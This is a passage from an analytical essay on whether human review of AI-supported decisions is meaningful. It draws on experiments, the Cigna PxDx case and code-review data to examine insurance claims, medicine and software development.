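If seeing the AI's answer distorts a reviewer's judgement, an organisation could ask her to decide before she sees it. This is an example of a cognitive forcing function, a device that makes people think before they can accept an easy answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provided early support for this approach. Online participants chose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before they saw the advice, some had to wait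 for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

As a group, these designs led people to follow wrong advice less often than designs that only showed the advice with an explanation. But the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so an employer who introduces such a system can expect complaints.

The heart-sound experiment tested the same idea on physicians. Of the 48 participants, 24 classified each recording before they saw the AI's advice and could then revise their answer. Overall, they did no better than those who saw the advice first. In the last block, where the advice was always wrong, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group.

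With ten recordings in a block and 24 people in each group, that gap amounts to little more than one recording per person, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but better evidence that it doesn't reliably protect people. By the last block, the physicians' final answers were less accurate than the ones they had given before seeing the advice, because they had abandoned correct judgements when the machine's advice differed.

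Judging first may still be worth the time if the organisation keeps the first answers. In the last block, every correct first answer was also a disagreement with the AI. A hospital that logged such disagreements would probably have seen them increase as the system failed, even though few physicians noticed anything. In a claims department, a second person could check each claim where the reviewer's first answer differs from the AI's. Okoone, a consultancy, suggests using disagreements this way in its blog post *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, but the idea needs its own test. It also requires reviewers to decide every claim from scratch, which uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

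### Reviewers who caught the errors

People do sometimes catch a machine's errors in ordinary work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation, and a tool shows them a risk score calculated from county records. For a time, a technical fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, so some of the scores the workers saw were wrong.

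The workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where an override required a supervisor's approval. "Wrong" here means miscalculated, so the result doesn't prove that every override was right for the child. But the study is more realistic than the laboratory experiments in that the errors were real, the workers had no idea they would be studied, and the decisions affected actual families.

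Much of the call workers' success probably came from the information they had. They had heard the allegations and could look at the county's records, so a low score for a family with a long and worrying history would have seemed odd. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment had only a recording, a picture of it and a few facts about the patient. A claims reviewer with access to the full file and time to read it is more like the call workers.

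### The time budget

Suppose the insurer expects each reviewer to clear 400 claims in an eight-hour shift. Without breaks, a reviewer has 72 seconds per claim to open the file, read the AI's recommendation, compare it with the evidence and record a decision.

If a proper reading takes six minutes, she can't give one to every claim. She might read 40 files properly, which takes half her shift, and spend 40 seconds on each of the other 360. At the AI's usual error rate, 40 of the day's 400 recommendations are wrong, and about four of those will be in the 40 files she reads properly if she picks them at random. If she catches 60% of those four and none of the rest, she corrects two or three errors, or about 6% of the day's total. The hurried reviewer caught 5%, so working conscientiously all day has hardly improved the result.

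She could do better by picking out suspicious files, and experienced reviewers surely try. But if the AI has misread a document, its summary may look ordinary.

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists time to assess the system's outputs as one condition for meaningful oversight. Time is probably the easiest condition for an employer to take away, because a manager can raise the daily target from 200 claims to 400 without changing a policy or revoking anyone's authority.

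### The price of disagreeing

Many small burdens can push a reviewer towards approval. Suppose she can accept a recommendation with one click but has to spend ten minutes writing a justification for each override. At the careful reviewer's usual rates, she would correctly override 24 of the day's 40 wrong recommendations and mistakenly override about seven of the 360 correct ones. Writing 31 justifications would take more than five hours, leaving about 25 seconds per claim for everything else, so she couldn't both keep up her catch rate and meet her target.

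The reviewer will probably start saving her objections for the worst cases. Her records will then make her seem to agree with the AI much more than she does.

The insurer may have good reasons to ask for justifications. They discourage careless overrides, and the software team can use them to learn what the AI gets wrong. But if the reviewer has to justify only overrides, disagreeing with the AI takes extra time she doesn't have. The insurer could shorten the form, count the writing time towards her target, or ask for reasons on a random sample of approvals as well.

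Overriding the AI can also be riskier for the reviewer than approving its recommendation. If she wrongly overrides it, the file contains her signed reasons for the mistake. If she wrongly approves, she can at least point to the AI's recommendation, although some organisations will blame her for that too.

Spatola argues that in workplaces with little time and high productivity targets, relying on the machine becomes "socially and cognitively rational". This seems right, and it is a reason to be careful with the phrase "automation bias". A reviewer who approves a denial in 40 seconds because she has 360 more to finish may not be biased. Training her to be more sceptical would make her more aware of errors but give her no more time to correct them.

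Financial incentives can affect what a reviewer wants to know. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as lenders who could consult an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. If an insurer rewards reviewers for savings, they might similarly never open the part of the file that would make them uncomfortable denying a claim.

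### Procedures kept for show

An insurer could discover most of these problems by planting a few errors in the queue. A classic theory in sociology suggests why it might prefer not to. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argue that organisations adopt many formal procedures because society regards them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. Having the expected procedures makes an organisation look legitimate, which helps it attract support and survive.

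These procedures often conflict with working efficiently. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations handle the conflict by decoupling, which means keeping the formal procedure while letting staff do something else in practice. This lasts only if managers and outsiders assume in good faith that everyone is doing their job properly. The organisation also has to avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap between procedure and practice.

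The claims department fits this description well. The insurer needs human review to satisfy its regulators, and it needs decisions on 400 claims a day. Reading each claim for six minutes would take 40 hours, so the insurer would need five reviewers where it now has one. If it keeps one reviewer and leaves its policy as it is, it satisfies the regulators on paper and gets its decisions on time. Nobody has to lie or intend to deceive anyone, as long as nobody asks what the reviewer can do in the 72 seconds available for each claim.

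The theory also suggests how to tell decoupling from ordinary overload. An insurer that wants its review to work will ask what share of errors its reviewers catch and be alarmed if the figure is 6%, while a decoupled insurer will count completed reviews.

But the theory can fit almost any failure after the fact. An insurer that has never tested its reviewers may be protecting a useful appearance of oversight, or nobody there may have thought to test them. Decoupling can also work in customers' favour, as when reviewers quietly ignore a bad target and read the files.

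### Cigna, Poland and Catalonia

The best-known alleged example of ceremonial review is probably at Cigna, a large US health insurer. In March 2023 ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong. It described a system called PxDx, which checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one that Cigna accepts as grounds for paying for the procedure. When it wasn't, company doctors signed the denials in batches. ProPublica reported that over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

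The reviewer with 72 seconds per claim has sixty times as long as Cigna's doctors did. Cigna disputed the story, saying that PxDx was a simple matching tool, not AI, and that it didn't lead to denials of care because the patients had already received their treatment. Even if both points are true, the patients could still have had to pay for that treatment themselves.

A better defence would be that experts had already settled the medical question when they drew up the list of diagnoses. If they did this well, many of the denials may have been correct. But even a good list couldn't anticipate every patient. Patients with an unusual reason for a test needed a doctor to read their file, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds, so for them the doctor's signature was ceremonial.

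Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. At that stage, a court assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling didn't decide how Cigna's doctors had conducted their reviews.

Critics of two European public systems have relied mainly on override rates. In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. A computer calculated the profile from an interview, and the clerk could change it. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, clerks did so in fewer than one case in 100. Accounts of the system attribute this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled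 against the legal basis of the profiling in 2018, and the government abandoned the system the following year.

Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and its results inform decisions such as parole. AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, reported that officials disagreed with the tool in only about 3% of cases.

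These low override rates don't prove that the reviews were ceremonial, because there may have been few errors to catch. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and never overrides a correct result would change 0.6% of decisions if the system were wrong in 1% of cases, and 3% if it were wrong in 5%. These rates are close to the ones from Poland and Catalonia. But if the system were wrong in 20% of cases, reviewers who changed 3% of decisions could be catching at most 15% of the errors. Error rates are especially hard to establish for systems that predict whether a prisoner will reoffend.

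The staff in both places also collected much of the information used in the calculation. A psychologist who has interviewed a prisoner and filled in the assessment may agree with the result because it reflects her own judgement. She may also have influenced the result through her answers, and a count of overrides would not include that influence.

The case that the Polish reviews were ceremonial is fairly strong, given the reported time pressure and fear of supervisors. For Catalonia, we can't tell from the 3% override rate alone whether officials deferred to the tool or agreed with it. The 1.2 seconds at Cigna are better evidence than either override rate, because a doctor would need longer than that to notice a patient the system got wrong, even if it were nearly always right.

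## Does a visible human reviewer make customers trust an AI-supported decision?

Customers usually know of a human review only from a sentence in a letter or on a screen. Researchers test the effect of such a sentence by varying what they tell people about who produced a decision or a piece of advice. Their results conflict, but in the most realistic experiment, people followed advice more often when they knew that a banker had the final say over an AI, even though the bankers hadn't made the advice more accurate.

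### The savings-bank experiment

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering whether to let customers invest in personal loans. These investments can pay well but lose money if the borrower defaults. The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans from a peer-to-peer lending platform, for which they knew whether the borrower had repaid. The network predicted defaults from seven facts, such as the borrower's income and the purpose of the loan, and was right for 73% of the loans it had not seen before.

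The researchers produced advice with a human in the loop by asking 27 experienced bankers to assess ten loans each. The bankers first judged each loan alone, then saw the AI's risk rating and gave a final rating and a recommendation to invest or not. The researchers picked two of each banker's recommendations at random and paid ten euros for each correct one.

The bankers did use their authority. Their final recommendations agreed with the AI's in only 70% of cases, but were on average three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance.

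Customers later saw advice on ten of the loans. The human version gave the recommendation that bankers had most often made after seeing the AI's rating. It differed from the AI's own recommendation on two loans. The bankers had corrected a mistake on one and introduced a mistake on the other, so both versions were right on seven of the ten loans.

In autumn 2021 the researchers recruited 137 customers in two branches and analysed the decisions of 130. For each loan, customers decided whether to invest or keep 100 euros, once without advice and once with it. A lottery then paid at least one customer in ten according to how one of their decisions turned out. One group learned that their advice came from an AI. A second group learned that it came from a bank manager who had worked with an AI and always made the final decision. A third group received the same advice as the second but was told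 only that it came from the bank manager.

On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, customers in the second group followed it 79% of the time, compared with 68% for customers who thought it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice, Yang and colleagues estimated the gap at 15.5 percentage points.

| Decisions compared | How much more often people followed the advice when a banker had the final say |
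|---|---|
| All ten loans, bank customers | 15.5 points |
| Loans that the adviser rated as riskier | 21.3 points |
| Loans that the adviser rated as less risky | 9.4 points (not statistically significant) |
| All ten loans, later online experiment | 7.1 points |

Yang and colleagues think the effect was larger for risky loans because people rely on a human when they feel unsure. They may be right, since the online experiment showed the same pattern. But each of the two estimates from the bank has a standard error of about six points, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

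Following the advice increased customers' payoffs. The researchers estimate that customers who knew a banker was involved ended up with payoffs about 45% higher than those who had only the AI, and that almost all of the gain came from the riskier loans. Because there were only ten loans, the 45% figure depends heavily on which borrowers happened to repay.

The comparison is also flawed, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Customers in both banker groups read that the manager's commission was designed to reward only advice in the customer's interest, and that the manager had no incentive to mislead them. Customers in the AI group read no such assurance about the bank's motives. Some of the 15.5 points may therefore be due to the assurance rather than the banker.

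The online experiment was partly meant to address this problem. In 2024 the researchers recruited 100 German speakers and analysed the answers of 87. Everyone received identical advice and similar descriptions of the adviser, and learned that the advice was right about 70% of the time. People still followed it more often when a banker was involved, but the gap was less than half the size. This smaller gap is probably a better estimate of the effect of a banker's involvement alone, although the participants weren't dealing with their own bank and may have had less reason to feel reassured.

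Expectations of greater accuracy don't seem to explain the effect. In the bank, customers followed the manager's advice about as often when they didn't know that an AI had helped, so they weren't responding to the idea of two advisers checking each other. Online, before learning who would advise them, participants guessed that a banker would be right less than 70% of the time and an AI about 70%, but they then followed the banker more.

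"Emotional trust" did differ, meaning how people felt about relying on the adviser rather than how capable they thought it was. A banker's involvement raised it among participants who were unsure of their own decisions, and people with more of it followed the advice more often. The evidence that beliefs about competence played no part is weaker, because answers to the three questions meant to measure those beliefs were so inconsistent with one another that the researchers dropped one question.

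### Experiments that found less

In an online experiment on nursing care, Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo also found that assuring people that humans were still in the decision loop raised their trust (*The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"...*, 2021). Expressed trust is weaker evidence than the bank customers' choices, since people's behaviour often doesn't match what they say.

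*Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026) reports two experiments on AI-generated investment research, the first of which contradicts Aoki's result. All participants read the same report, but the researchers attributed it to a human, an opaque AI, a transparent AI, or an AI under human supervision. Participants found the report least credible when they believed it came from the supervised AI.

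The differences in credibility were small, and the supposed source had no effect on how people invested, so the experiment is poor evidence that mentioning a supervisor does much harm. But it counts against the common assumption that mentioning one always helps.

The second experiment tested five beliefs that might explain why readers find some sources more credible than others. The most important was "perceived oversight adequacy", the reader's inference that someone competent had reviewed the work before it reached them. This suggests that naming a person does little unless readers also believe that person did the job properly.

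Evidence of quality may matter less to people than this suggests. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* reports a 2025 experiment in which some participants had a human financial adviser, some had an AI with no assurance of quality, and others had an AI that had been through either certification or formal verification (a mathematical proof that software meets its specification). Neither form of assurance made a detectable difference to how much people invested. People entrusted slightly more money to the human than to the AI advisers taken together, but the researchers describe that comparison as exploratory.

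### What could reconcile them

Whether people trust a human more than an AI may depend partly on whether they have to act on the advice. In a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) described by the American Marketing Association, people who had to decide whether to follow advice generally preferred it from humans, while people who only evaluated it rated AI advice just as highly. This fits the bank, where customers had money at stake, but it fits the investment research less well, because the source made no difference to people's investments there either.

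People's beliefs about what the human had done are probably more important. The bank explained to its customers at length that the manager combined her own expertise with the AI's information, could disagree with the AI, and always made the final recommendation. Customers can't tell from a label such as "human-supervised" whether the supervisor read anything, and some might even take it as an admission that the AI needs supervision.

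A study of hospital errors supports this reading. According to an account by Cambridge Judge Business School, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked people to react to cases in which medical care had injured a patient. The researchers distinguished three arrangements: the AI did the main task with limited oversight from the doctor, the doctor reviewed or built on the AI's output, or the doctor made an independent assessment and worked the AI's input into it. People held the hospital significantly less responsible under the third, closer arrangement.

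Differences between the settings may matter too. The bank's customers were in their own branch, deciding whether to risk money on a stranger, while the other participants were reading a report. Chance is another possible explanation because the samples were small, with only 42 customers in the bank's main group.

If customers' trust depends on how the reviewer's work is described, an insurer gains little from saying "our team oversees all AI decisions". It may gain a good deal from telling a customer that a named nurse read the surgeon's letter and decided the claim herself. Unfortunately, the insurer can make the second statement as easily as the first, even if the nurse had only 72 seconds to review the claim.

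### Why a person is reassuring

*Human oversight of AI*, an In-Mind article by Markus Langer and colleagues, includes a thought experiment that helps show what customers may be assuming. Two hospitals use an AI tool called DocBot to draw up treatment plans. AutoMedica uses the plans as written, while at BetterTogether a doctor reviews each plan and may change it.

Patients have good reasons to prefer BetterTogether. They may expect the doctor to catch DocBot's mistakes, notice what is unusual about them, and show some sympathy. They may also expect to be able to ask for an explanation, hold somebody responsible if the treatment goes wrong, and perhaps persuade the doctor to change their mind.

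These are all assumptions about the doctor's job, and the way the hospital has organised that job may make them false. She may understand DocBot's output no better than the patient does, and she may have no authority to change it. Langer and colleagues argue that patients may still trust the hospital more, because a human's presence alone can make the process feel familiar. They compare this to the picture of a credit card that appears when someone pays with a phone.

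The doctor's review may also fail to improve the plans. Suppose DocBot is right in 90% of cases and doctors are right in 80%. If the doctor always replaced DocBot's answer with her own, BetterTogether would do worse than AutoMedica. She helps only if she can tell which of DocBot's answers are wrong, and In-Mind's article cites research suggesting that people find this difficult. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County show that it is possible, at least for people with information the machine lacks.

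Customers may also overestimate the reviewer because they think they know what she does. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) asked people how well they understood how a judge assesses whether a defendant will reoffend. The average answer was 5.35 on a scale from 1 to 7. Other people answered the same question about an algorithm and averaged 3.96.

The researchers asked another group of participants to explain the process in detail before rating their understanding. The average rating fell to 3.22 for the judge and 3.03 for the algorithm. People had understood neither very well, but they thought they understood the judge until they tried to explain the judge's reasoning. The same thing happened when the decision-maker was a recruiter assessing video interviews or a radiologist reading scans.

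Bonezzi and colleagues argue that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another human does it the same way. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to predict reoffending, and told others that people find it very hard. They measured how much participants overestimated their understanding by how far their ratings of it dropped after they tried to explain. Participants overestimated their understanding of the judge by 1.38 points if they were told that predicting was easy, and by 0.48 points if they were told that it was very hard. What they were told made no significant difference to how much they overestimated their understanding of the algorithm.

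In another of their experiments, people who first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist lost most of their illusion of understanding her. The researchers also report that the illusion leads people to trust human decisions more than algorithmic ones.

These experiments compared humans with algorithms, not reviewed AI with unreviewed AI, but the same habit could easily mislead an insurance customer. She would probably assume the reviewer did what she would do, which is open the file and read the surgeon's letter. A reviewer with 400 claims to finish can't do that for most of them, and nothing in the denial letter would lead her to suspect this.

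### The hope of changing somebody's mind

In-Mind's article cites research by Henrietta Lyons, Tim Miller and Eduardo Velloso (2023) to support the idea that people expect to communicate more easily with a human and perhaps persuade one to change a decision. Persuasion depends on contact, but most reviewers in the claims queue finish their work before the customer hears anything. A customer can't persuade a reviewer who has already signed the denial and won't read her reply.

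An appeal offers that chance in principle. Lyons and colleagues had earlier studied how people and organisations think about contesting decisions, in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021). Many wanted human review, but few asked whether it would be fit for purpose. That is a serious omission, since an appeal to a reviewer who approves nearly everything is no more useful than the first review was.

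People seem to distinguish between having a reviewer and being able to object. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) summarises an experiment in which the ability to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. The experiment measured perceived fairness rather than trust, and oversight may have had an effect that it didn't detect. The result is still plausible, because an appeal lets customers supply missing records, which they can't do just by being told that someone has reviewed their file.

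To appeal effectively, a customer has to know what to object to. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that people need to know the reasoning behind a system's development and use as well as the explanation for its outcome. An ordinary explanation might tell the customer that her operation counts as cosmetic, and a process-centred one might add why the insurer lets software classify operations at all. She could then object to the procedure as well as the result. The paper is a proposal and doesn't test whether such explanations help people win appeals.

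### Can customers detect a ceremonial review?

A customer sees only one decision, so she learns very little about the reviewer. Suppose she thinks her insurer is equally likely to employ a careful reviewer, who catches 60% of wrong denials, or a hurried one, who catches 5%. She then receives a denial that she knows is wrong. The careful reviewer misses 40% of wrong denials and the hurried one misses 95%, so the chance that she has the hurried one is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.40), or about 70%. She has reason to be suspicious but can't be sure, and most customers don't even know for certain whether their denial is wrong.

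The wording of the letter is unlikely to help. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (2025) describes an experiment in which managers evaluated research briefs from analysts, some of whom had used GPT, OpenAI's language model. When nobody disclosed this, 78% of managers thought GPT had contributed to briefs where it had, and 73% thought so where it hadn't, so they were essentially guessing. Disclosure changed the figures to 84% and 44%, which was an improvement, but many managers still suspected GPT where it hadn't been used.

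This evidence is indirect, because the managers were trying to detect an AI's part in writing something, not a human's part in checking it. If anything, the customer's task looks harder, because the managers had a whole research brief to read, while a careless review may leave no trace in a letter that software drafted.

The evidence about what happens when people find out is also indirect. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people trusted individuals and organisations less after learning that those individuals and organisations had used AI. The researchers attribute this to a loss of perceived legitimacy. Their participants learned only that AI had played a part. A customer who discovers that her human review took 1.2 seconds also learns that the company gave her a false impression, so her trust would probably fall further. The experiments don't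 measure that further loss, and a customer who never expected much of her insurer may have little trust to lose.

If admitting to using AI makes customers trust a company less, companies have a reason to say less about the software and more about the human reviewer. A company that does this may look more trustworthy than a competitor that describes the same process candidly, as long as nobody investigates it the way reporters investigated Cigna.

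### Is reassurance worth having?

Reassurance can benefit people because many of them avoid advice from algorithms even when it is better than their own judgement, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. Yang and colleagues suggest that giving a human the final say could reduce it. In their experiment, the bankers didn't improve the recommendations, but their involvement led customers to follow advice that was mostly right, and the customers earned more.

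Whether this helps customers depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose that a banker's involvement leads customers to follow the advice in 15.5 more decisions out of every 100, and that the advice is right with probability *p*. Each time they follow it instead of doing the opposite, their chance of being right changes from 1 − *p* to *p*, so the expected number of correct decisions changes by 15.5 × (2*p* − 1). Customers make about six more correct decisions per 100 if the advice is right 70% of the time, as it was in the bank, the same number if it is right half the time, and about six fewer if it is right 30% of the time.

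The calculation assumes that people follow bad advice as readily as good advice. A working paper by Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, suggests that they often do. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. When an AI chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of participants who chose it rose by more than 20 percentage points, and when the chatbot promoted the worse fund, that share fell by almost 30 points. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest in the sale.

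Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people towards whichever fund they were promoting, although less effectively than the chatbot. This doesn't contradict the savings-bank experiment, which held most of the advice constant and varied its supposed source, while Greubel and colleagues' advisers had to do their own persuading. But their result suggests that customers may accept a human's reassurance even when the underlying decision is unsound.

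Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a human presence could lead customers to rely on poor advice. They caution against applying their results where an AI's predictions are unreliable, and recommend that firms monitor quality to guard against that reliance. That is sensible, but a firm benefits from reassuring customers whether or not it monitors quality.

Reassurance can also discourage people from objecting. In the hospital study, people were less likely to say they would file a complaint when the doctor had worked closely with the AI. The business school's account suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting their AI systems as part of a collaborative process. That description is accurate if doctors make their own assessment, but a hospital whose doctors only glance at the AI's output could also use it, and receive fewer complaints about errors that its doctors had made no serious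 attempt to catch.

In the claims queue, 40 of the week's 200 proposed denials are wrong. At their usual catch rates, the careful reviewer leaves 16 of the wrong denials in place and the hurried one leaves 38. Suppose a quarter of denied customers would normally appeal, but a reassuring sentence about human review cuts this to an eighth, whether or not the denial was right.

About 20 of the rightly denied customers are then spared an appeal they should lose. This benefit is about the same with either reviewer, but the harm is greater with the hurried one. The sentence discourages about five wrongly denied customers a week from appealing when the reviewer is hurried, compared with two when the reviewer is careful. If appeals correct 60% of wrong denials, about three customers a week lose money as a result with the hurried reviewer, and about one with the careful reviewer.

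The halving is only an assumption, and insurers could measure the true effect by varying the wording of their letters. But the sentence does the most damage where the review is worst, and customers can't tell whether their insurer's review is good or bad, so the sentence alone doesn't justify trust.

The insurer may also find it harder to notice the problem. It learns about errors its first reviewer missed when customers appeal successfully. When reassured customers stop appealing, it loses that source of information, and a manager who sees fewer appeals could easily conclude that the reviewers are doing better work.

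## How does ceremonial review affect employees' trust?

Employees can often tell how an AI decision was reviewed, while customers can only guess what happened before a denial letter went out. Some employees carry out the reviews. Others are subject to the decisions, because their employer uses AI to help decide on hiring, pay, shifts or dismissals.

An employee may also trust the AI, her manager and her employer to different degrees. A claims reviewer might trust the AI because it is usually right and her manager because he defends her overrides, but distrust the insurer because it prints her name on denials she had no time to read. Researchers rarely measure all three together. Many record only what employees do, so any conclusion about employees' trust is partly guesswork.

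### Taking the blame

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who had limited control over an automated system but protects the technology by taking the moral and legal blame when it fails.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

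Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that this account leaves out the control room's designers and the managers, who had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a pipe. Repair work on that pipe set off the accident. The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash, who got almost no warning, was in a similar position to the operators.

The hurried claims reviewer is exposed in the same way. She reviews 400 claims a day and signs off on about 38 of the AI's 40 errors, or about 9,500 in a 250-day working year. When one of them leads to a lawsuit, the insurer can produce her signature and a written policy that told her to read the file.

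Elish studied how other people assigned the blame and did not examine what the operators came to think of their employers. Still, a reviewer who makes this calculation has good reason to distrust the insurer, even if she rates its software highly.

### Three radiology departments

Responsibility can also make reviewers wary of the AI. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) quotes a chest radiologist who asked, "How can you trust the machine that much?" and pointed out that doctors remain responsible for the diagnosis.

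The researchers spent ten months in a large US teaching hospital, where they watched radiologists make more than 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews. The 40 radiologists they studied worked in three departments. Each department had its own AI tool, for detecting lung cancer, detecting breast cancer or estimating the age of a child's bones. The radiologists formed their own opinion first and then looked at the AI's answer, which came without reasons and differed from theirs in most cases.

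The lung radiologists investigated these disagreements. When the AI marked a spot they hadn't flagged, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring images, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. In one case the AI marked three spots that a radiologist hadn't flagged. After checking, he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "engaged augmentation", meaning experts work out how the AI's answer relates to their own and are willing to change their minds.

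The breast radiologists each saw more than 100 patients on a typical day and averaged less than three minutes per case. They glanced at the AI's results and usually dismissed them. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said. The bone-age radiologists were puzzled that the AI gave answers such as "11 years 8 months" when their reference book had one picture for each year. They rechecked the x-ray and the book, found nothing new and rarely changed their opinion. Lebovitz and colleagues call this pattern unengaged.

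Doctors in these two departments consulted the AI ceremonially and made the real judgement themselves. The hospital could truthfully say that a doctor and an AI had both examined every mammogram, although the AI seldom affected the result. Patients may have been no worse off, but the researchers had no long-term health records to show whether the doctors were right to ignore the AI.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three factors that may explain the difference between the departments: whether the AI reduces the radiologist's uncertainty, how much time she has, and how much other evidence she can examine. A CT scan, for example, shows the lungs in many thin slices, whereas a bone-age x-ray is a single picture of a hand. General attitudes to AI and the tools' published accuracy don't explain the difference, because all three departments were positive about new technology and all the tools had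 good accuracy figures. Three departments that differ in several ways at once are too few to separate the suggested factors.

Time pressure alone probably doesn't explain this, though. The lung radiologists were also overworked, but they made time for the AI because they had found that it sometimes caught things they missed. One called it "mission-critical". They had a basis for trusting the AI because they could check its answers against something else, as a claims reviewer can by reading the surgeon's letter.

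### Code that AI wrote

Software development offers a larger and more recent record of reviewers under pressure. A developer who wants to change a program submits a "pull request", which a colleague usually reviews before the team merges the change into the shared code. The system logs each step, so researchers can see how reviewers respond when AI makes code easier to write.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a medium-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for each engineer to merge twice as many pull requests within a year, with the help of AI. By the end of the study period, the company had roughly met the target and labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

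| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

Total volume tripled because the company also had more developers, but the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

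Some changes are fine as they are, so an approval without a comment isn't necessarily ceremonial. But if reviewers had read the extra code as carefully as before, they should have found more to comment on, unless the code had become much better. It seems they could read only a fixed amount carefully, and approved the rest without reading it carefully.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that were not merged rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of the total. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems fair, because developers would presumably have had to undo more changes if the company had begun to ship large amounts of visibly broken code.

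These rates can't show whether the human reviews were any good. A reviewer who approves everything will have a high merge rate. The revert rate is more informative because it depends on what happens after the review, but it includes a fault only if somebody notices it and undoes the change instead of patching it. A security hole might go unnoticed for years. The number of reverts can also grow even when the revert rate doesn't. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while pull requests rose to 1.8 times.

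Even a perfect count of the faults that got through wouldn't show whether human review had got worse, because better code can make up for worse review. In the claims queue, the careful reviewer misses 16 of the week's 40 wrong denials. Suppose a new version of the AI makes only 17 such errors, and the insurer replaces the careful reviewer with the hurried one, who catches 5%. About 16 wrong denials still reach customers. Successful appeals would stay at the same level, so the insurer couldn't tell from them that human review had almost stopped working. At the software company, AI reviewers may also have caught faults that people used to catch.

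When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. Reviewers apparently gave AI-written code at least as much attention as other code, though the volume of changes left less attention for each one. The comparison shows only a correlation, because the company decided which pull requests got the label.

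Evidence from open-source projects, where anyone can inspect the code and often propose changes, is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without any explicit review. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merged almost nothing without review, and that merging AI agents' code unreviewed was becoming less common. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than those written by people.

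Some of this disagreement may come from how researchers count. *3100 Opinions* calculates a rate for each project first, so that a few very large projects don't dominate the result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that AI-written pull requests were typically about eight percentage points less likely than others to get a human review, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. Skipped reviews may therefore be concentrated among a few very prolific contributors.

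### What code reviewers say they trust

These logs don't record what reviewers thought. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers in 31 countries, most of whom had seen at least ten AI-written pull requests. About 78% said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common.

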